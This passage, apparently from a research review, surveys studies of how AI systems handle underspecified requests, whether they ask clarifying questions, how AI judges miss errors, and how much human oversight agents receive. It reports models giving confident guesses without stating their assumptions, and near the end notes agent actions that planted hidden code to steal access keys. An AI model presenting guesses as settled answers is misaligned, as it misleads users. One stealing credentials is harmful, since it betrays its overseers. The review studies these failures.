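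Preferences mattered least in this experiment, and Wen and colleagues advise users to concentrate on scope and terminology. That advice suits factual research better than decisions. Only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions contained a preference that could be removed, and many of the preferences tested were for a comparison or a format. But a minister's preference for higher wages over wider reach in a training programme could reverse the recommendation.

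### Why the mistake is hard to see

Missing context hardly changed the accuracy of the citations. With complete questions, 71% of the documents that GPT-5.4 cited supported the claims attached to them, compared with 69% with the least complete questions. For DR Tulu, the figures were 50% and 51%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so checking the citations would not reveal that context was missing.

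A reader who looks up every source in the tranexamic acid report may find that the papers exist and support its claims. The report's fault is that it doesn't fit the reader's purpose, which isn't stated anywhere in the report. Someone with a patient bleeding after a tonsil operation would probably notice the emphasis on lungs, but a colleague asked to check the report without knowing why it was needed might not.

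Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, show how this happens with financial questions. Each Indian mutual fund comes in a Direct plan and a Regular plan, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. If someone asks how much the HDFC Flexi Cap Fund has earned, the right answer depends on which plan the investor holds. In the three years to September 2026, the Regular plan returned 13.97% a year and the Direct plan returned 14.72%.

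In the first experiment, three models answered questions using data from a lookup tool. When the tool returned every relevant figure, clearly labeled, the models gave 7 wrong answers out of 126. When it returned a single, vaguely labeled figure that was not the quantity requested, they gave 96 wrong answers. For example, GPT-4.1 had to report the net inflow into a category of funds (money invested minus money withdrawn). The tool returned a field named "growth", which held the change in the funds' total value. GPT-4.1 reported that number as the net inflow, although it was 2.9 times the true figure.

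These were mostly older models, but four of five further models also gave between 99 and 113 wrong answers out of 126 on the same questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, a current model, gave 38 and usually pointed out the gap or asked about it. The mistake is partly understandable, because people would also normally assume that a lookup tool had returned what they requested.

Another experiment gave eleven current models clearly labelled figures for both plans. Most of them reported both, but the order of the columns influenced which came first. Of the 145 answers that showed both plans, 130 began with the plan in the first column. Nothing was hidden from the user in those answers, and the researchers did not test whether people act on the first number they see.

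Yadav and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge could catch the wrong answers caused by vague labels. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 96 wrong answers and 61 acceptable ones, with different information each time.

| What the judge received besides the question and answer | Wrong answers it passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers it rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| What the user meant | 18 | 15 |
| What the user meant, and the data | 43 | 15 |
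| What the user meant, the data, and what each field measures | 0 | 23 |
| The data only | 53 | 15 |
| The data, and what each field measures | 42 | 17 |

Giving the judge the data made it pass more wrong answers, presumably because the numbers matched. It caught every wrong answer only when it was told both what the user meant and what the data measured. Without being told what the user meant, it still passed 42 answers that relied on one reading of a vague question without saying so. A human reviewer who receives the answer and its evidence, but not the purpose of the request, also lacks the information needed to find this kind of error.

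### Guesses that read like answers

Underspecified questions are common even in the tests researchers use to measure AI systems. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify questions from four widely used sets, and it labelled between 16% and 53% of each set as underspecified. The paper's title is one of the questions, and it doesn't specify the championship, the year or what counts as rich. The classifier agreed with existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time, so the shares are rough.

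When the researchers had a model rewrite the underspecified questions to make them complete, GPT-4o's score on those in one set rose from 37% to 57%. The rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so this gain is an upper limit. Still, some wrong answers that seem to show a model's ignorance are caused by faults in the question.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), by contrast, took information away from complete questions. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then removed the person or thing each question was about while keeping the same correct answer. For example, a question about the tribe of Geronimo, the Native American leader, became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

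| Result | Complete questions | Incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The models gave about half as many correct answers to the incomplete questions, while the share of all questions they answered wrongly hardly changed. Of the answers they attempted, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions, so users had more reason to doubt an answer they received. The models may have skipped the questions that were hardest to guess, so a fairer comparison uses only the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. In 97 of these, the model was right on the complete question and wrong on the incomplete one, while the reverse happened in 20.

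The wording of the answers gave little sign that context was missing. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, with words such as "might" or "I think", and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or stated whom or what the model had assumed the question was about.

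The researchers told the models to answer accurately and concisely and used the lowest reasoning settings available, both of which may have contributed. The questions were also short and factual, with one correct answer each. In a long report on an open question, a system has more room to state its assumptions, but readers can more easily miss them.

### Choosing what to predict

On a high-stakes task, an AI system can build a tool that answers the wrong question. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts people's risks. In one setting, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. They want to know how likely each child is to be reported again within six months if nobody investigates.

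Past records don't directly show how likely a child is to be reported again without an investigation, because earlier investigations changed what happened. Suppose 100 children had identical records. Workers investigated 50 of them, and 5 of those were reported again. Of the 50 they didn't investigate, 20 were reported again. A program that learns from all 100 will predict a 25% risk, but the hotline needs the risk without an investigation, which was 40%. The program would therefore underestimate the risk for similar children, because investigations had helped some of the children in its data.

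In symbols, let X be the information recorded about a child, let T be 1 if workers investigated and 0 if they did not, and let Y be the outcome. An ordinary program estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for children with that record. The hotline needs E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation. Under certain assumptions,

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The right-hand side is the average among children whom nobody investigated, so one solution is to train the program only on those cases. The main assumption is that, among children with the same record, the decision to investigate was unrelated to how they would have fared without an investigation. There must also be some uninvestigated children of every kind for which the hotline wants predictions.

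Zhang and Coston tested the same problem in health care, where the program predicts a patient's costs without extra care, and in employment, where it predicts a person's earnings without job training. They wrote seven versions of each request, with different amounts of guidance, and collected 9,240 responses. An AI judge read the code to check whether it would estimate the right quantity. These are the shares of responses that did.

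| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the setting | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the setting | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, main assumption and method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Exact target, main assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

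The "older" models were available in August 2026 and the "newer" ones in September. The plain description explained how past decisions affect outcomes and when people would use the predictions, without using statistical language or stating the exact target. The newer models could evidently solve the problem but lacked information indicating that it was the one to solve. For the older models, context alone was often not enough. The high score for employment without guidance may be due to familiarity with the data, which come from a job-training study well known among statisticians.

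Many responses mentioned the problem without fixing it. With no guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes, then supplied code that did not account for this. Most of those responses also warned that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation, but that warning helps only an analyst who reads it and knows what the hotline needs.

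Correct code can still depend on facts that only the hotline's staff know. If workers used to investigate whenever a caller sounded frightened, but nobody recorded the caller's tone, the method's main assumption fails. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models exactly which cases to train on, only 21% of the responses with suitable code named any assumption behind the method. For the older models, the figure was 2%.

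### Which missing information can a system find for itself?

Like Anthropic, Wen and colleagues want agents to distinguish missing information that they can find by searching from missing information that only the user can provide. The information missing from these experiments falls into three broad kinds, and search helps much more with some than with others.

| Missing information | Example from the training programme | Can search or documents supply it? |
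|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | How many trainees found work | Often, if someone recorded them and the agent has access |
| Aims and values | Whether higher wages matter more than wider reach | Sometimes, if the people responsible have decided and written it down |
| Unwritten organisational knowledge | One region counted its trainees differently for a year | Rarely, except through traces in old messages and files |

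The facts of a case are the easiest missing context for a system to find. In another of Yadav and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to work out how much an investor would receive from selling part of a fund. The investor lived outside India, so tax would be deducted before the payment. The question didn't mention this, but the agent could look it up in the investor's profile. In the final runs, which also covered a second tax question, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the necessary fact without prompting and gave the right answer all 20 times.

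Access to information alone was not enough for weaker agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the investor's residence in all 15 runs of one test, but in 14 of them it repeated a calculator's figure for Indian residents. On the second question, GPT-4.1 applied a tax rule that India had replaced in 2024. It answered correctly in all five runs when the researchers added the current rule to the instructions, but never without it.

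Sometimes a fact the AI needs isn't in any file. When the researchers deleted the investor's residence from the profile, in all 20 runs Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed the investor was an Indian resident and never mentioned that this information was missing. Likewise, an AI can't look up a symptom that a patient leaves out.

Aims and values are harder to look up. An agent may find a programme's purpose in a law or a minister's letter, but these documents often list several purposes without ranking them, and past decisions may reflect a different minister's priorities. In Zhang and Coston's study, the aim that made the difference could be described briefly, but only by someone who knew how the hotline would use the predictions.

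Much of the scope missing from the junior researchers' questions was similar. A search can show that a drug treats bleeding in both the lungs and the throat, but not which one the researcher is studying. If the minister hasn't yet chosen between wages and reach, nobody can supply the missing aim. The task is then open as well as missing context, and an agent can help most by showing how the recommendation depends on the choice.

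Organisational knowledge is the hardest kind for an outsider, human or AI, to obtain. Kwa and colleagues compared the people who maintained METR's software with skilled contractors who had never worked on it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. AI agents failed at it in all 30 attempts.

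The contractors often lacked knowledge of the project's tools, which they could have looked up, while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the project's wider context. This evidence covers only a handful of problems and models from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may well do better. Some of this context is recorded in writing. In the Rust project's chat archive, for example, models found many of the discussions behind a goal or an issue. An agent can use such records only if the organisation keeps them and grants access.

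The maintainers' knowledge also helped them judge finished work. They scored a proposed fix in an average of 3.5 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for contractors, and their scores agreed much more closely with each other.

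## Do AI systems notice what they have not been told, and ask?

A system that can't look up missing information can still ask for it. To ask well, it must recognise that information is missing, identify what it needs to know, and choose to ask instead of guessing. A system may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent assessing the training programme might realise that its instructions are incomplete but ask how long the report should be, when it needs to know what the minister wants from the programme.

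### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request has more than one reading. "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" could be a request to translate the phrase or to name the flower with that symbolic meaning. By contrast, "What dose should this child get at 15 milligrams per kilogram?" is underspecified. It has only one reading, but nobody can answer it without the child's weight.

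Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish ambiguous requests, which have a complete answer for each reading, from requests that lack critical information, which have no correct answer until someone supplies it. A system can therefore answer both readings of the flower question in two sentences. In the child's case, it can only explain the calculation unless it asks for what is missing. Many requests have both problems. For example, "Who was the president?" lacks a year, so it has a different reading for every year.

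### Noticing a gap without mentioning it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 short factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models typically included an answer in more than 95% of their responses. The models that asked for clarification most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

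Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their recognition rates probably overstate how well they detect ambiguity. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. The models also attributed more ambiguities to shared names than people did, and fewer to unclear scope, such as whether a question about where a war took place should be answered with a continent or a battlefield.

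When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, the models asked for clarification even less often and got no better at recognising ambiguity, although their average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%. A passage about one film of *Annie* makes "Who played Annie?" look answerable, but it can't show which film the user has in mind. This is worrying for research agents, because they read a great deal before they answer.

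These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compared people and models, found that people also seldom asked when wording was ambiguous, and that the ambiguity mostly seemed to be a deliberate way of keeping the conversation short. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. Models designed to reason at length asked more than other models. Letting an ambiguous phrase pass isn't always a fault, then, but it is when a wrong guess would do serious harm and be hard to spot, as in a long report.

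Wen and colleagues studied that setting by sorting responses to their incomplete research questions according to whether the agent asked the user a clarifying question, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. These are the results for questions from ResearchQA and another test, DeepResearch Bench, that were stripped of scope, precise terms and preferences.

| Test | Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
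|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

When a question lacked only its scope, no agent asked about it in more than 2% of cases on any test.

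For three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill by guessing, which would make the comparison unfair to stated assumptions. The scores also cover only the first answer, so they leave out the benefit of letting a reader correct a stated assumption, such as that the patients are adults, and ask again.

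### Finding the right questions

Noticing that information is missing is easier than knowing what information is needed. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how incomplete a problem is by the number of facts a model would need to be sure of the answer. For example, if a model has to identify an animal that can swim as a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle, it may need up to three facts: whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. The researchers built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, which let them check whether a model had learned enough to answer separately from whether it answered correctly.

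On the logic problems, the models nearly always recognised that something was missing, judging a problem complete in only 0.6% of cases. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model chose exactly the right facts to request in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. They solved the problems correctly when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so their weakness was in working out what to ask for.

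The models often stopped asking too early. When they followed a poor opening question with a useful one, 12 of 14 models gathered enough information almost as often as when they began well; the difference was at most five percentage points. The more facts were missing, the more success depended on continuing to ask. The order of the questions also mattered in problems based on clinical guidelines. For example, whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next.

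All these problems had a definite answer, and most came with a fixed list of facts to choose from. Nobody can write such a list for an open task like the programme recommendation, so the right question is presumably harder to find.

Current models ask about much of what they should when asking is their assigned job. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models question simulated patients, order tests and record a diagnosis in 333 cases written by clinicians. The clinicians also listed the topics that the model had to raise, typically four per case. GPT-6 Astra raised 88.0% of them on average and Claude Opus 5.5 raised 84.4%. With four topics per case, GPT-6 Astra's rate is equivalent to missing about one topic in every two cases.

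To fully pass a case, a model had to make the right diagnosis, cover every listed topic and complete every required test or other clinical step. No model did this in more than 30% of the cases, although the best diagnosed 90.7% correctly. Missed steps explain much of the gap, since Claude Opus 5.5 completed every required step in only half the cases. A correct diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a model asked everything it should have.

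### Asking during long tasks

Interrupting someone costs more when an agent is hours into a job than in a chat. Pu and colleagues tested agents on long tasks by removing information from complete instructions. A language model first divided each set of instructions into pieces and labelled each piece as part of the goal, a constraint, an input (such as the location of a file) or background context. It then scored how critical each piece was and how easily an agent could guess it:

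priority for removal = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The researchers deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks and ran agents on what remained. If every attempt failed, they classed the missing information as critical to the outcome. If the agents reliably succeeded, they could evidently infer what was missing. This gave 285 incomplete tasks from three existing tests. In some runs, agents could ask a simulated user questions, but it answered only those about the deleted information.

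The results below are from 100 tasks that required software tools. Success means completing the task at least once in three tries.

| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
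| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered 43% to 67% of the lost success. The 100% scores arise because the researchers chose tasks those three models could already do. Gains were much smaller on simulated office work, at 4 to 7 percentage points. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

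GPT-5.2 also asked too much. On the tool-use tasks, it gained less than half as much per question as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among runs that included questions, an AI judge found unnecessary ones in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its runs with questions. The most common fault across the models was packing several questions into one.

A vague detail could be more misleading than a missing one. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently assumed the wrong thing. Deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to notice.

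### Why models guess, and how training can change that

AI companies train models partly by rewarding responses that people rate as helpful. Su and Cardie argue that models therefore learn not to express their uncertainty whenever doing so doesn't earn a high rating. Automatic grading can have the same effect. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and a clarifying question both earn nothing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than asking. Asking could earn points only if the grader let the user reply and then scored the model's next answer.

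Training data may also contain too few examples of people gathering information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) suggests this explanation for medicine, where models learn mostly from cases presented with all their information. Neither group tested its explanation, but another experiment shows that rewarding models differently can lead them to ask better questions.

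Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about incomplete software bug reports before a separate agent tried to fix the bugs. They first estimated which kinds of information mattered most to the agent's success. Details of the error, such as an error message, ranked highest, though this order is uncertain. They also studied which questions users could answer. Someone reporting a bug can usually say which version of Python they have, but not the order in which the program's internal components run.

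The researchers trained CLARITI on 3,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that score well. The score for each set of questions had four equal parts:

- the share of questions whose answers were not already in the report;
- the share that were neither generic nor repetitive;
- the share that the user could answer;
- the average importance of the information requested.

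An AI judge applied the four parts in that order, and a set that failed one part got no credit for the later ones. Otherwise, the model could have scored well on answerability by asking for things the user had just said.

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
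| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three bugs in a test of 250 reports, which is best treated as a tie. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions and still recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. GPT-5 is now an old model, and current models may choose their questions better.

Rewarding answerable questions made the largest difference. Without that part of the score, CLARITI asked 2.5 questions on average, and the agent fixed 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think the useless exchanges cluttered the information the agent had to work with.

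### The burden on the user

A clarifying question returns part of the work to the user, who may be busy or may not know the answer. For example, a junior researcher may leave out a technical term because they have never heard of it. This objection is serious, and the CLARITI experiment supports it. Even after training, the model's answerability score was only 0.37, where 1 means the user could answer every question. GPT-5 scored about the same. The users were simulated and could consult the complete bug report, so real users would probably answer fewer questions.

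When the user can't answer, a system can give a conditional answer. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) analysed 453 conversations about emergencies from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In 180 of the 453, physicians judged that the need for emergency care depended on missing facts. HealthBench accepts either a request for those facts or an explanation of what to do in each case. An agent could likewise explain what it would recommend if the minister cares most about wages and what it would recommend if reach matters more. This becomes impractical as the number of unknowns grows, since five yes-or-no unknowns produce 32 cases.

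Answering an assistant's questions can also make people less careful with its next response. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Some recommendations broke a requirement in the user's instructions. In one case, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves, followed the answer, and then recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

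Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among the others. They also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted more of the correct recommendations too, probably in part because those recommendations suited their preferences better. But they accepted 60% of the recommendations with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with an error elsewhere.

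These were small, hypothetical decisions, and people may be more careful when choosing a medical treatment. Even so, someone who has just briefed an agent thoroughly may feel that it has understood and so check its work less closely, which would cancel some of the briefing's benefit.

### Do models ask more when the stakes are higher?

The rule for when a question is worth asking implies that AI systems should ask more often when a mistake would be more serious, but there is little evidence on whether they do. A fair test would give a model pairs of requests that lack the same information and differ only in how serious a mistake would be. The closest studies vary something else or have no low-stakes requests for comparison.

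*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) counted the questions that models asked about high-stakes personal decisions. With the same stakes, GPT-4o asked no questions in 42% of its responses, while o4-mini asked six or more in 51%. The models also tended to ask more when the scenario was less clear-cut, which suggests that they respond to how open-ended a task is.

HealthBench directly tests whether models ask for missing health information. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* as detecting that important clinical details are missing and asking for them. Their company's medical assistant scored 0.62 out of 1 for context on the 1,000 hardest conversations, but that score also covers how well responses suit the user's role and region. Overall scores are even less specific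 because they combine asking with accuracy, completeness and other qualities. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports overall scores of 0.62 to 0.63 for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 on mental-health conversations.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a more recent model, failed to seek necessary context less often than older models or physicians who wrote their own responses. OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no figures for this failure. Health conversations alone also can't show whether a model asks less when little is at stake.

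In one medical experiment, AI models asked least just before the most consequential decision. Braitsch and colleagues gave 32 models 20 complex blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds, and let them request test results and other information. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which determined long-term treatment. Models that obtained more information were generally more accurate. The drop doesn't prove that the models ignored the stakes, because by the last round the conversation was long and they had already proposed a diagnosis, and either could explain it.

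Instructions about asking have the clearest influence on how much a model asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was waiting to answer questions, and in others that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs with the first instruction and 124 with the second. The extra questions helped, as the average share of each task completed rose by 25.6 percentage points with the available user and 16.7 with the busy one. The model also asked more when the missing information was critical to completing the task, but the experiment did not vary how much harm a failure would do. Users who want more questions on a high-stakes task should therefore say so rather than count on the model to infer it.

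## How much human input do AI systems take in real use, and is it falling?

Several of the experiments on clarifying questions used simulated users that had the missing information and supplied it when asked. Real people forget things, may not know which details matter, and sometimes ignore a good answer. The input a system receives and how much it helps therefore depend on who supplies it.

### Who supplies the input

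*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

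When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

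The conversations show where the relevant condition got lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Missing context largely explains the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Command R+ could search the web, but its users did no better than the others, because a web search can't supply symptoms that a person forgot to mention.

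The second drop happened after the model had already given a useful answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7% correct. The models also made it hard to tell good advice from bad. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

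The models date from 2024, and the participants were not really ill. OpenAI says newer models ask for missing details more often, which should reduce the first loss, but it is less clear that they would reduce the second.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with an AI model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overestimate how much clarifying questions would help the public.

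People who know the subject can supply better input. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. For example, an accountant who has never programmed in Python can still count as an expert on a Python script that reconciles accounts, by stating exactly which rules it must enforce and catching the month-end case it gets wrong.

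Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. A session counted as a verified success if the user's goal was met and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Occupation mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. Knowledge helped most when something went wrong. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without having produced any code, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

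One weakness is that the ratings of users' knowledge and success came from the same transcripts. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for another reason could make its user look like a novice. Comparing sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, as Anthropic did, doesn't remove this problem. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good results in other fields. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors using a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

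Experts got more work from Claude per message than novices did. An expert's message typically led Claude to take 12 actions and produce 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's. But people still made about 70% of the planning decisions on average, such as what to build and what counts as finished. They made only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

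### How often people step in

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much help agents need inside their own research groups. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) mistook those hours for the time the agents spent.

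This figure is consistent with a good deal of independence, because somewhat under half of those successes may have needed no intervention. It also excludes failures. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks and needed no help with 27 of those 60, they would have completed 27% of all tasks alone, and the published figure would still be "more than half".

The same researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, which accounted for a minimal share of the agents' output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces). Token counts are a poor measure of who makes decisions, because a decision to drop a project can be written in a few tokens. However, OpenAI states directly that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

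By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much research.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports more recent OpenAI figures showing that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Tasks of the same length can evidently need very different amounts of help.

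Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

That is compatible with AI writing most of the code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code and human developers then review it. A person can direct a change in two sentences and read the result without writing any of the code. It is also compatible with faster progress. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called using AI to build its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment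 for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Anthropic's corresponding figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three companies, because OpenAI counted successful tasks, Google counted code changes, Anthropic estimated a share of work, and each used its own definition of human help.

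### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and Claude's next stop. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

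That interpretation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks. Their turns may also be longer, which would give them more chances to interrupt. If a newcomer's turns averaged 5 actions and an experienced user's averaged 12, as they did for novices and experts in the other study, the interruption rate per action would fall from 1% to 0.75%. Some people may also switch to automatic approval because they are tired of clicking, which would cast doubt on how carefully they approved actions before.

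Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked much more often than the research agents Wen and colleagues studied. This may be partly because Claude Code has a planning mode that encourages questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

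To see what agents do outside Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls made by agents that other companies built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are best treated as upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

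Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but a long job consists of many actions. If the irreversible ones were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would contain 0.8 of them on average, so many such jobs would include at least one.

Most actions scored low for risk, while autonomy varied widely. Trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Few groups of actions scored high on both. The riskiest group, which involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, though Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

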